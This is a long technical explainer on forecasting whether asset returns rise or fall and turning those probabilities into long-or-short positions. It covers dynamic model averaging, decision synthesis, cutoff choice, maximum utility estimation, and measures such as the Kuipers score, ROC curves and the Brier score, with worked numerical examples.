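If x is still 1.5 in May, p is 0.562. If the fall in April was 4%, L and the cutoff have not changed, so the investor switches to a short position. A rise in April would have increased p to 0.584. The fall changes p slightly more than the rise would have because it was the less likely outcome.

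The estimate changes more when the coefficient was more uncertain beforehand. If its variance had been 0.40 instead of 0.04, the same fall would have moved the estimate from 0.20 to −0.08, and the model would have switched from momentum to reversal in a single month.

Step 3 is an approximation. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier distribution of θ₁ by the probability of the observed sign. The product has no simple formula, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution. In this example the approximate estimate matches the exact peak of the product to four decimal places. The formula that McCormick and colleagues print for this step lacks a minus sign, so code that follows it will move the coefficient the wrong way. *Dynamic model averaging* (McCormick, Raftery and colleagues, 2025) documents a free R implementation.

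The update uses only the sign of the return, so a fall of 0.1% and a fall of 10% change the coefficient equally. It also ignores any other April news that doesn't change a predictor. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, argues that updating on the observed outcome alone is realistic for coin tosses but not for weather. By the second morning, a weather forecaster knows whether it rained on the first day and also has new measurements from stations around the world. Vovk would judge such a forecaster by letting an opponent bet at the forecaster's odds. If the opponent can multiply a small stake without ever risking more than that stake, the forecasts do not agree with events.

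McCormick and colleagues tested their method on 72,189 appendectomies from 1996 to 2002, when the share of keyhole operations rose from 6% to 24%. An earlier analysis with constant coefficients had found no significant difference between Hispanic and white children. With drifting coefficients, the estimated odds of keyhole surgery were equal until about 2001, but by the end of 2002 they were nearly 1.5 times as high for Hispanic children. The method's average squared error, about 0.14, matched that of the best of 512 models with constant coefficients. This is a good result because nobody could have known in 1996 which model would be best. But the method had about 860 outcomes a month to learn from, and a futures contract would give it only one.

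### Why the average probability is what counts

The forecast of 0.574 treated the estimate of θ₁ as exact. Suppose instead that an investor thinks p is equally likely to be 0.46 or 0.66. The expected utility of each position is linear in p, so its average over the two values equals its value at their average, 0.56. This investor should therefore take the same position as one who is certain that p is 0.56, provided that G and L are the same whichever value of p is correct.

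The average p differs from the p calculated from the average coefficients. Suppose the logit is equally likely to be 1.30 or −0.70, so its mean is 0.30 and its variance is 1. The two probabilities are 0.786 and 0.332, which average 0.559, whereas a logit of 0.30 gives 0.574. The logistic curve flattens as p moves away from one half, so a logit 1 above the mean raises p by less than a logit 1 below the mean lowers it. If the logit is normally distributed with the same mean and variance, the average p is 0.562.

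With a cutoff of 0.571, this difference reverses the position. Plugging in the mean coefficients makes the long position look better than the short one by 0.04% a month, when it is actually worse by 0.14%. In this case, any logit variance above about 0.18 reverses the decision. In the worked update, the variance was 1.5² × 0.04 = 0.09, which reduces p only to 0.573, so going long in April was still correct.

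Larger variances are common when the record is short. A model with an intercept and one predictor, estimated on 36 months of data without forgetting, has a logit variance of about 0.22 when the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean. With seven unrelated predictors, all one standard deviation from their means, the variance is about 0.9.

Averaging p over the uncertainty in the logit moves it towards one half, which can change a short position to a long one if the cutoff is below one half. The earlier estimate of the S&P 500's cutoff was 0.463. A logit of −0.16 gives a p of 0.460 and a short position, but if −0.16 is the mean of a logit with variance 1, the average p is 0.467 and the investor should go long.

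The forecasting formulas in Levy and Lopes and in McCormick and colleagues plug in the mean coefficients, even though both papers average over the coefficients when calculating how well a model predicted the last sign. Not averaging in the forecast matters most in the first years of a contract's record and least for models with few predictors. Averaging corrects only for uncertainty about the coefficients, so p can still be miscalibrated if the model is wrong.

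### Learning which look-back period to trust

An investor also has to decide how far back to measure momentum. An asset can have risen over the past year but fallen over the past month. Levy and Lopes use look-back periods of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months. They treat each combination of periods as a separate model, giving 127 models per contract, and initially weight them equally.

The weights change every month in two steps. Before the forecast, the investor raises each weight to a power α, which is either 0.99 or 1, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. A power below one moves the weights slightly towards equality. Once the return is known, the investor multiplies each weight by its model's forecast probability of the sign that occurred, and rescales again.

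There are two ways to turn the weights into a forecast. Dynamic model averaging takes the weighted average of all the models' probabilities, and dynamic model selection uses only the model with the largest weight.

For example, suppose there are only two models. One has a twelve-month look-back, a weight of 0.60 and a p of 0.60. The other has a one-month look-back, a weight of 0.40 and a p of 0.50. Suppose also that both values of p stay the same for three months, α is 0.99, and the asset falls in April and May.

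| Month | Weight, twelve-month model | Weight, one-month model | p by averaging | p by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| May | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.600 |
| June | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.500 |

With a cutoff of 0.571, an investor who averages is short in all three months. An investor who selects is long in April and May and switches to short in June because the one-month model has overtaken the other. If the asset had risen in April and May, selection would have given the better position in both months.

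Each month, Levy and Lopes choose the α that best fits the sign of the latest return, as they do with λ. Their formula uses April's return to choose April's α, so an investor would have to forecast April with March's α.

The signs of monthly returns provide little evidence about which model is better, so the weights adjust slowly. Suppose that one model always gives a p of 0.55, which is correct, and another always gives 0.50. With a constant α of 0.99, the better model's weight settles around 0.62, and the worse model still has the larger weight about a quarter of the time. With a constant α of 1, the worse model has the larger weight about 17% of the time even after 30 years. This is a reason to average the models rather than select one, though selection did slightly better in Levy and Lopes's tests.

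In the futures data, the one-month look-back received the most weight, and the longer look-backs lost weight after the market rebound of 2009. One would hope to see this change, because a twelve-month trend is slow to reflect a sudden reversal.

### When choosing one month at a time is optimal

The investor in these examples finds the best position for April and then does the same for May. This gives the best result over many months only if April's position does not affect what the investor can earn or learn later. Trading must therefore cost nothing, the investor's trades must not move prices, and the investor must learn the same thing from a long position as from a short one.

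An investor who is risk-neutral, or who maximizes the logarithm of final wealth with freely chosen position sizes, can treat each month separately because the quantity they maximize is a sum of monthly results. Other risk-averse investors may want a position that pays off when later opportunities get worse.

Trading costs break the first condition because a switch that costs more than it gains in one month can pay off over six, as the earlier example showed.

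Tallman and West (2023), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, meet the second condition by assuming that their portfolio is too small to affect the market. They leave turnover and planning over several periods as open questions. A central bank cannot assume that its decisions have no effect, because it changes interest rates in order to change inflation. Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, therefore make each model's forecast depend on the path of interest rates being considered for the following eight quarters.

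The learning condition holds for investors because the price of an asset is public whatever position they take. It fails for a bank, which finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose a loan earns 3 if the borrower repays and loses 4 otherwise, so the cutoff is again 4/7. The bank is considering a new type of borrower, whose repayment rate is equally likely to be 80% or 30%. The average is 55%, so a single loan loses 0.15 on average. But if the first borrower repays, the estimated probability of repayment rises to 66%, and a second loan earns 0.65 on average. If the first borrower defaults, the bank stops. The whole plan earns −0.15 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.20 on average, so the bank should make the first loan even though p is below the cutoff. An investor has no such reason to take a position that loses on average, except perhaps in a market so thin that only trading reveals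 the price.

### Weighting models by their decisions

The weights in dynamic model averaging depend on how well each model predicted the sign of the return, but the investor cares about how much money the model's positions would have made, which also depends on the size of the returns. Chernis and colleagues make the general point that a model that has forecast well may be a good guide to decisions but is not guaranteed to be.

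Tallman and West introduced Bayesian predictive decision synthesis, which grew out of work on combining forecasts at the Bank of England. *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025) explains that one model may forecast inflation better when inflation is high and another when it is low, so the models' weights should depend on an outcome that nobody knows yet. Tallman and West also let the weights depend on how well decisions turn out.

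One part of the method scores past decisions. Each period, the investor multiplies a model's weight by e^(τs), where s is the return on the position that the model recommended and τ determines how strongly the weights respond. Take the two models again, with weights of 0.599 and 0.401 in April. The twelve-month model recommends a long position and the one-month model a short one. If τ is 0.05 per percentage point, the weight of the twelve-month model after April is:

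| April's return | Weight based on predicting the sign | Weight based on the position's return |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0.544 | 0.575 |
| −4% | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| −10% | 0.544 | 0.355 |

Scoring by return gives large moves more weight, as it should for an investor, but one extreme return can then outweigh the rest of the record. Tallman and West (2024) faced this problem when choosing models for trading currencies in *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios*. On January 15, 2015, the Swiss franc broke away from the euro and gained nearly 30% against the dollar. They excluded that day because it would have dominated the results for the whole period.

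The other part of the method uses the returns that the models' positions are expected to earn next. With weights of 0.60 and 0.40, there are four combinations of model and outcome:

| Model | Outcome | Probability | Return on the model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month (p = 0.60, long) | Rise | 0.36 | +3% |
| Twelve-month (p = 0.60, long) | Fall | 0.24 | −4% |
| One-month (p = 0.50, short) | Rise | 0.20 | −3% |
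| One-month (p = 0.50, short) | Fall | 0.20 | +4% |

The average return over the four is 0.32%. The investor sets a slightly higher target, such as 0.42%, multiplies each probability by e^(τs) and rescales them to sum to 1, choosing τ so that the new average equals the target. Of all distributions with that average, the result has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. For the 0.42% target, τ is 0.0084 and the probability of a rise, p, goes from 0.560 to 0.562. This is below the cutoff of 0.571, so the investor still goes short. The target would have to be about 0.84%, more than two and a half times the original average, to raise p above the cutoff.

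The adjustment deliberately raises the probability of outcomes in which the recommended positions do well. Tallman and West say that the result is not a traditional predictive distribution, and Chernis and colleagues warn that an overly ambitious target can produce unreasonable results. With a modest target, the adjustment can change a long-or-short decision only when p is close to the cutoff. It is mainly useful for choosing the sizes of many positions at once.

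Tallman and West also give some weight to a deliberately vague baseline model, in case all the other models are wrong. For direction forecasts, a natural baseline would be a model that always forecasts the base rate of positive returns.

Related methods differ in what they score. *General Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2024) combines experts according to the losses they each predict from following their own advice, and tests the idea in simulations. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) estimates from data how the weights should vary with the outcome. Its preferred version forecast theater revenue best of the four models compared, but the comparison did not cover decisions.

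The evidence that weighting models by decisions earns more money is mixed. Tallman and West tested this approach on 13 currencies and market indices over 325 trading days, from January 2009 to March 2010. Their method had a higher return and a higher Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) than Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by fit alone. However, a version that scored only past decisions did worse than Bayesian model averaging. The full method also aimed for a higher daily return, between 0.1% and 0.2% compared with 0.1% for Bayesian model averaging, so the difference in returns is hard to interpret.

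Their 2024 test on nine currencies addressed this by including a version of Bayesian model averaging with a doubled return target. The first version of decision synthesis did no better than that, and Tallman and West concluded that most of its gain came from the higher target. They then changed how they set the targets, taking into account how widely each part of the score varies. The yearly Sharpe ratios for the revised version, across all the settings they tried, were:

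| Year | Decision synthesis | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.12 to 2.21 | 2.17 |
| 2020 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2021 | 1.84 to 2.34 | 0.88 |

The advantage comes almost entirely from 2021. One good year out of three is weak evidence, and neither test used direction forecasts or a choice between two positions.

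## Choosing the cutoff by search, and correcting the probabilities

The cutoff rule treats p as the true probability of a rise, however the investor combined models to get it. Suppose the forecaster is overconfident, and the asset in the running example rises in only 55% of the months with a forecast of 0.60. The cutoff is 0.571, so the investor goes long, although a short position would earn 0.30% a month more on average. Like any error in p, overconfidence changes the position only when the cutoff lies between the forecast and the true probability.

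### Recalibrating on past forecasts

The simplest way to detect the problem is to collect past forecasts near 0.60 and count how often the asset rose. Measuring that frequency with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 400 such forecasts, which is 33 years of data even if every monthly forecast is near 0.60.

A logistic regression uses the data better, because forecasts of every size help to estimate the same two numbers. The investor takes past forecasts and the outcomes that followed, and fits

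logit(corrected p) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(p)

The forecasts must come from a model that had not yet been fitted to the outcomes, since a model usually looks better calibrated on the data used to fit it. If β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1, the forecasts need no correction. A β₁ below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident, and β₀ corrects forecasts that are too high or too low throughout. With β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 0.5, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.55, as in the example.

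This correction turns a raw forecast of 0.64 into 0.571, so the investor could take the same positions by leaving the forecasts alone and raising the cutoff to 0.64. But that cutoff is right only for one payoff table. If the average loss changes next month, an investor with corrected probabilities only has to recalculate L/(G + L).

Even two numbers are hard to estimate from one asset. If the raw forecasts have a standard deviation of five percentage points around one half, β₁ has a standard error of about 0.53 after 360 months. A true value of 0.5 would be hard to tell apart from 1 (no correction needed) or 0 (the forecasts are worthless). Pooling 50 unrelated assets forecast by the same model would reduce the standard error to about 0.07. Real assets move together, so the gain from pooling is smaller but still large.

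### Other ways to set the cutoff

The investor can also set the cutoff without using G and L, most simply at one half. With that cutoff, if β₀ is 0, overconfidence cannot affect the result, because shrinking a forecast towards one half never moves it to the other side.

Another choice of cutoff is the base rate, so that the investor goes long when a rise is more likely than usual. This cutoff is right for an asset with an average return of zero, but too high for one that gains on average. With the earlier estimates for the S&P 500 (a base rate of 0.565 and a cutoff of 0.463), an investor who uses the base rate goes short at a forecast of 0.55, although a long position would earn about 0.6% a month on average.

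The third approach is to try many cutoffs on past data and keep the best one. Levy and Lopes did this as a check on their main results. Every month, for each contract, they chose the cutoff that would have given the most correct calls over the previous three years of forecasts. One version searched from 0.49 to 0.51 in steps of 0.001, and the other from 0.45 to 0.55 in steps of 0.01. Their most accurate model was right in 53.3% of months with a fixed cutoff of 0.50, 53.2% with the narrow range and 53.0% with the wide one. Some of the simpler models improved and others got worse, but none changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

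This result is not surprising, because with calibrated forecasts the most accurate cutoff is always 0.50. A long position is right with probability p and a short one with probability 1 − p, so accuracy is highest when we go long only if p is above 0.50, whatever the costs a and b. When a and b differ, 0.50 is the wrong cutoff, and more data only brings the result of a search for accuracy closer to it.

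For example, suppose the asset in the running example has calibrated forecasts of 0.44, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.62, each in a quarter of months.

| Cutoff | Forecasts that lead to a long position | Months right | Average return a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (0.50) | 0.52, 0.55, 0.62 | 56.3% | 0.19% |
| Base rate (0.533) | 0.55, 0.62 | 55.3% | 0.37% |
| L/(G + L) (0.571) | 0.62 | 52.8% | 0.44% |

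The most accurate cutoff earns less than half as much as the derived one. Neither of Levy and Lopes's grids goes as high as 0.571, so their search could not have found the best cutoff in this example.

Searching for a cutoff also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the forecasts are worthless and the asset rises in half of all months at random. If the investor tries every possible cutoff on 36 months of data, the best one is right in 62% of those months on average. With 360 months the figure is still about 54%, slightly higher than the real accuracy of Levy and Lopes's best model. Levy and Lopes avoid this bias by testing each cutoff on the following month, which was not used to choose it.

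The investor can instead search for the cutoff with the highest past return or utility, rather than the one with the most correct calls. This search needs no estimates of G and L. It also corrects for miscalibration, since with enough data it would find the cutoff of 0.64 for the overconfident forecaster. But it needs a lot of data, because returns are noisier than counts of correct calls and one crash can determine which cutoff comes out best.

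### Maximum utility estimation

A search over cutoffs takes the forecasts as given, whereas Elliott and Lieli fit the forecasting model itself to the decision. They reason that an investor who only has to choose between long and short doesn't need an accurate p everywhere, only an accurate estimate of where p crosses the cutoff as the predictors change.

Logistic regression is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. The fit is therefore a compromise over the whole range of the predictors. According to *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score*, the resulting probabilities would also have earned the most on past data for a bettor with logarithmic utility. They can be too bold or too cautious for a bettor with other preferences.

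Maximum utility estimation replaces the likelihood with the investor's own payoffs. The investor chooses a function h(x, θ) of the predictors x, such as θ₀ + θ₁x, and goes long when it is positive. The coefficients θ are the ones that maximize

S(θ) = average over past months of w × sign[h(x, θ)]

where w is a if the asset rose that month and −b if it fell (+6 and −8 in the running example). A short position scores the reverse of a long one. (Elliott and Lieli write the weight as (a + b)(Y + 1 − 2c), where Y is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. This is twice w, which makes no difference to the best θ.) If a and b are equal, the method simply maximizes the number of correct calls, which is the maximum score method that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975.

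The function h only has to have the same sign as p − c, which is a much weaker requirement than getting p right. If p rises steadily with a single predictor, it crosses a fixed cutoff at most once, so a linear h is enough whatever the exact shape of p. A cubic h can handle three crossings.

The best θ is hard to find because S(θ) is a step function. A small change in θ usually flips no positions, so the score stays the same, and when a position does flip, the score jumps. Methods that follow the slope don't work, so Elliott and Lieli use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a lower score to escape a local peak.

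They tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities. In the first design, the logit of p is −0.5x + 0.2x³, so p crosses the cutoff of 0.50 three times, and they fitted each model to 75 observations. The second design has two predictors, a cutoff of 0.75 and 500 observations, and none of the logistic regressions can reproduce its probabilities. The table gives the utility that each rule earned on new data, as a share of what an investor who knew the true p would earn. The figures in brackets are for the data used to fit the models.

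| Design | Form of the model | Logistic regression | Maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor | Straight line | 37% (86%) | 50% (146%) |
| One predictor | Cubic | 73% (139%) | 67% (226%) |
| Two predictors | Straight line | 60% (65%) | 71% (94%) |
| Two predictors | Cubic | 60% (77%) | 81% (135%) |

In the first design, the cubic logistic regression does best because it has the correct form. When the model is wrongly restricted to a straight line, maximum utility does better than logistic regression because it puts the line's single crossing where it earns the most. Investors would often not know that the straight line was wrong, since a standard test detected the missing curve only about a third of the time. In a variant where the cutoff rose slightly with x, the straight-line logistic regression earned 12% of the available utility and the maximum utility version earned 32%. Their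 accuracy was 53% and 54%, so comparing accuracy would have missed nearly all of the difference.

The figures in brackets show overfitting, the method's main weakness. A score of 226% means that the fitted rule earned more than twice what the true probabilities would have earned on the same 75 observations. It did so by fitting noise in those observations, and it scored 67% on new data.

### Limiting the overfitting

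Su (2019), in *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction*, reduces the overfitting by penalizing flexible models. One version of the penalty works like this:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Among all the rules that a type of model allows, such as all cubics, find the one whose average score in the first half exceeds its score in the second by the most.
3. Subtract this gap from the best score that the type of model achieves on the full data.
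4. Repeat for each type of model and use the one with the highest remaining score.

A large gap in step 2 means the model is flexible enough to do well in one half by chance. Su's better versions repeat the split with random halves and average the results.

With 500 observations and a design close to Elliott and Lieli's second one, the penalized method earned up to 69.5% of the available utility. The cubic without a penalty earned 68.1% and the logistic regressions about 60%. The penalty helps a little, but most of the gain over logistic regression comes from maximizing utility. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, earned only 27%. Its standard form is designed for a cutoff of one half, but the right cutoff here was 0.75.

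Su's results are much less favorable when the logistic regression has the correct form. In that case, the regression earned 94% of the available utility, compared with 67% for the best penalized version. Elliott and Lieli found a gap of only six points in a similar design with far fewer observations. Su's gap may be larger partly because simulated annealing with default settings can easily miss the best θ.

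### Reweighting and other shortcuts

With many predictors, finding the exact maximum is impractical. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, show that there is an easier way to reach the same decisions. The investor fits an ordinary logistic regression but counts each rise a times and each fall b times, then goes long when the fitted value is above one half. At a true probability p, the weighted regression aims at

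pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

which is above one half exactly when pa > (1 − p)b, the original rule. In the running example a p of 0.60 becomes 0.53 and a p of 0.55 becomes 0.48. The same weights work with neural networks and other machine learning methods, and they can differ from one case to the next. The paper's own application is to decisions about detaining people before trial.

Reweighting cannot fully replace maximum utility estimation, because the two are equivalent only when the model is flexible enough to follow the true probabilities. In Elliott and Lieli's first design, the cutoff is 0.50, so a and b are equal and the weights have no effect. A reweighted straight-line regression would still earn only 37%.

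Lee and Yang (2006), in *Bagging binary and quantile predictors for time series*, point out another drawback of maximizing the score directly. The errors in the estimated coefficients shrink only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving them takes eight times as much data rather than the usual four. Lee and Yang suggest forecasting a quantile of the return instead. In the running example, p is above 4/7 exactly when the 3/7 quantile, the return that the asset has a 3/7 chance of falling below, is positive. The investor can estimate this quantile from the values of past returns, which contain more information than their signs. They also tried bagging, which means refitting the model on many resampled versions of the data and taking a majority vote. They conclude that bagging may help in small samples but not in large ones.

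*Bi-objective Cost-sensitive Machine Learning* (James, Leung and Prokhorov, 2023) trains models to predict the direction of US stock indices, using option prices as the costs of the two mistakes. The price of a call option is the cost of wrongly predicting a rise, and the price of a put is the cost of wrongly predicting a fall. The paper trains on an equal mix of this cost and the usual likelihood measure, keeps the threshold at 0.50, and reports better risk-adjusted returns than with the likelihood alone. But a call and a put with the same expiry date and a strike price near the market price should cost almost the same. The option prices therefore probably do more to give volatile periods extra weight in the fit than to separate a from b.

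### Short records and forecasts near one half

In Elliott and Lieli's first design, the true probability ranges from 13% to 87%. Forecast probabilities for returns vary far less. Anatolyev and Baruník (2017), in *Forecasting dynamic return distributions based on ordered binary choice*, note that such probabilities are hard to predict and so stay close to their average. This makes any search for a cutoff harder, because two cutoffs lead to different positions only in months when the forecast falls between them.

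An investor could search past returns to choose between cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.571 for the earlier asset with forecasts of 0.44, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.62. The two cutoffs lead to different positions only in months with forecasts of 0.52 or 0.55, about 18 months in three years. With three years of returns, the chance that the investor picks 0.50, the worse cutoff, is a little over one in three. With 30 years, it is still about one in six.

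An investor who instead estimates L/(G + L) can use the size of every past return. After three years, the estimate has about a 20% chance of being below 0.52, which leads to the same positions as a cutoff of 0.50. It has about the same chance of being too high, above 0.62. After 30 years, the chance that it is below 0.52 is less than 1%.

The derived cutoff is therefore the better choice if the forecasts are calibrated. If they are overconfident, more data on G and L won't correct the error, but a search on past returns eventually will. An investor who forecasts many assets with the same type of model doesn't have to choose between the two, because miscalibration that comes from the method should be similar for all the assets. The investor can pool them to estimate β₀ and β₁ and still calculate G and L for each one. Three years of data on a single asset is too little to estimate the correction,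 and the most the investor can do is distrust forecasts that are only slightly above the cutoff.

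## Measuring the quality of the forecasts and of the positions

An investor who has settled on a cutoff still needs to know whether the resulting positions are any good. The most direct check is Granger and Pesaran's score, which adds a (the cost of a wrong short) for each long position in a rise and subtracts b (the cost of a wrong long) for each one in a fall. Let q be the base rate, H the share of rises in which the investor was long, and F the share of falls in which the investor was long. Then

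Average gain over always being short = q × a × H − (1 − q) × b × F

Several common measures of forecast quality are this formula with particular values of a and b. They rank rules correctly for an investor with those costs, but may not for other investors.

### One hundred forecasts

Suppose the asset in the running example (G = 3%, L = 4%) rises in 65 of 100 months, and a forecaster gives four different probabilities, all calibrated. These forecasts vary far more than real monthly forecasts do, to make the differences easier to see.

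| Forecast | Months | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The next table compares three cutoffs, along with an investor who ignores the forecasts and is always long.

| Rule | H | F | Months right | H − F | Average return a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 100% | 100% | 65 | 0 | 0.55% |
| Cutoff 0.50 | 93.8% | 82.9% | 67 | 0.110 | 0.79% |
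| Cutoff 0.571 | 76.9% | 57.1% | 65 | 0.198 | 0.85% |
| Cutoff 0.65 (base rate) | 49.2% | 22.9% | 59 | 0.264 | 0.73% |

Accuracy, the share of months in which the position was right, is highest at a cutoff of 0.50. Accuracy equals qH + (1 − q)(1 − F), which can be rewritten as (1 − q) + [qH − (1 − q)F]. The term 1 − q is the same for every rule, and the bracket is the gain formula with a and b both equal to one. So accuracy ranks rules correctly when the two mistakes cost the same. Here the costs differ, and accuracy does not distinguish the derived cutoff from always being long, although the derived cutoff earns 0.30% a month more.

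The last measure in the table, H − F, is the Kuipers score. It is zero for any rule that ignores the forecasts, whether always long, always short or random. The gain formula is proportional to H − F when qa = (1 − q)b, or q = b/(a + b). The Kuipers score therefore ranks rules correctly when the base rate equals the cutoff, which is also when the asset's average return is zero. In the example the base rate is 0.65 and the cutoff is 0.571, so the rule with the best Kuipers score earns the least of the three that use the forecasts.

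It helps to split a rule's return into two parts. Write s for the share of months in which the investor is long and m for the asset's average return. Then

Average return = (2s − 1) × m + 2q(1 − q)(G + L)(H − F)

The first part is what the investor would earn by being long equally often but in randomly chosen months. The second part is the gain from choosing the right months. For the cutoff of 0.571, the two parts are 0.22% and 0.63%. The Kuipers score measures only the second part, so owning an asset that tends to go up does not raise it.

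The value of forecast accuracy depends on the market, even under a single trading rule. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, generated artificial daily forecasts with a chosen accuracy and used them to trade one futures contract at 1988 prices, paying $50 for each purchase and sale. At 50% accuracy, a nearly risk-neutral trader lost about $6,200 over the year in both corn and soybeans, which was almost exactly the trading costs. At 55%, the trader gained about $6,400 in soybeans but still lost about $1,700 in corn, where typical price moves were worth less relative to the costs.

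### Testing for directional skill

An investor who is right in 65 of 100 months may have skill or may just own a rising asset. In 1992, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a test that distinguishes the two by comparing the investor's accuracy with the accuracy expected if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. If returns are positive in a share q of months and the investor is long in a share s, the expected accuracy is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). For the cutoff of 0.571, this is 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.56, so the rule's accuracy of 0.65 is nine percentage points better than chance.

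The documentation for statsmodels, a statistics library for the Python language, gives the full formula, which divides this excess by its standard error. The algebra simplifies a good deal. The excess accuracy is 2q(1 − q)(H − F), so it is positive exactly when the Kuipers score is. The whole statistic is

S = √n × (H − F) × √[q(1 − q) / (s(1 − s))]

where n is the number of forecasts. This is √n times the correlation between the direction of the position and the direction of the return. With no skill, S follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. Here S is 2.06, and luck alone would produce a value that high about 2% of the time. An investor who is always long has no score, because both the excess and its standard error are zero.

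Granger and Pesaran pointed out this link between the Kuipers score and the market-timing tests used in finance. In the earlier test, Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton check whether the share of rises caught plus the share of falls avoided is greater than one. That sum is H + (1 − F), so it exceeds one exactly when H − F is positive.

Realistic forecasts need long records to pass the test. For an asset that rises half the time, a rule that is right in 53.3% of months has a correlation of 0.066 with the outcome. S then takes about 620 months on average, or 52 years, to reach 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test. This is one reason to test a method on dozens of futures contracts instead of one.

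The test also assumes that successive observations are independent. *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2014) found in simulations that the test declares skill far too often when observations are dependent. A monthly forecast that stays positive throughout a two-year rise has in effect been right once, not 24 times. *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) addresses the same problem. The problem is probably minor for the signs of monthly returns, which are close to independent, but serious for overlapping twelve-month returns.

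Eransus and Novales (2014), in *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, also criticize the test for ignoring how much is lost from each mistake. Their example has 100 observations in four categories: large falls, small falls, small rises and large rises. One set of forecasts always has the wrong sign. Another always has the right sign but the wrong size. The four-category version of the test gives both the same score, because neither is ever in the right category. Their alternative assigns a loss to each combination of forecast and outcome and compares the average loss with the loss from forecasts unrelated to the outcome. In a two-by-two table with fixed losses a and b this changes little, since the improvement over unrelated forecasts is q(1 − q)(a + b)(H − F), which is again proportional to the Kuipers score. The adjustment matters when the loss depends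 on the size of the move.

Stanislav Anatolyev and Alexander Gerko's 2005 test uses the actual returns. According to *Directional Accuracy Tests*, documentation for the R package tstests, the null hypothesis is that the forecasts bring no excess profit. The excess, 0.63% in the example, is the rule's average return minus what the same mix of long and short positions would earn in random months. If every rise is 3% and every fall 4%, the test statistic is 2.06, as before. If the sizes of the rises and falls instead follow a half-normal distribution, the statistic drops to about 1.6, because returns are noisier than their signs.

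### Every cutoff at once

H and F both depend on the cutoff, so a single pair of values describes the forecasts only at one investor's cutoff. Plotting H against F for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which came from research on detecting signals in noise. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the cutoff is so high that the investor is never long, and ends at (1, 1), where it is so low that the investor is always long. The curve for worthless forecasts is the diagonal between those points, and the curve for perfect forecasts passes through the point where H is 1 and F is 0.

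The best point on the curve depends on the investor. *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies* (Jordà and Taylor, 2011) shows that it is where the slope equals (1 − q)b/(qa), although the paper plots H against 1 − F, which gives a mirror image. In the example that slope is 0.72. The curve rises by 0.81 for each unit of F between the cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.571, but by only 0.66 between 0.571 and 0.50. It is therefore worth going long in the months added by lowering the cutoff to 0.571, but not in those added by lowering it further to 0.50. An investor who maximizes accuracy uses a slope of 0.54 instead, and one who maximizes the Kuipers score uses a slope of 1.

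Jordà and Taylor trace the distinction between the quality of forecasts and the value of acting on them to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who studied tornado forecasts in 1884. Peirce measured "the science of the method" with what is now called the Kuipers score, and its "utility" with a formula that includes costs and benefits.

The area under the curve summarizes all cutoffs in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen rise had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen fall, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for forecasts no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. In the example it is 0.66, and the standard error would be about 0.06 if the forecasts were no better than chance. The area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but make the forecasts useless to an investor who took them at face value.

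Jordà and Taylor's main change is to weight each monthly rise by its share of all the gains and each monthly fall by its share of all the losses. Suppose there are two rises, of 1% and 9%, with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.50, and one fall of 5%, with a forecast of 0.60. The small rise ranks above the fall and the large one below it, so the ordinary area is 0.5. The weighted area is only 0.1, because the large rise accounts for 90% of the gains. The weights can also reflect risk aversion by counting returns more heavily in bad economic times.

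Weighted versions of H and F give a weighted Kuipers score. If the average return is zero, the same condition as before, total gains and total losses in the record are equal, and this score is the rule's profit as a share of the profit from perfect foresight. Jordà and Taylor's formula gives twice that share, which would put a perfect forecaster's profit at 200% of the maximum.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

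The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a rise and the outcome, counted as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. A lower score is better. Christoffersen and colleagues used it to judge their direction forecasts for stock markets. In the example, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.2095, compared with 0.2275 for always forecasting the base rate.

The Brier score looks like a purely statistical measure, but it is also an average of decision losses. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that this holds for a whole family of scores. Take an investor with cutoff c and scale the costs so that a is 1 − c and b is c. If the asset rises, the investor loses 1 − c when the forecast p was below the cutoff. If it falls, the investor loses c when p was above the cutoff. Averaging over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives

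Loss in a rise = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

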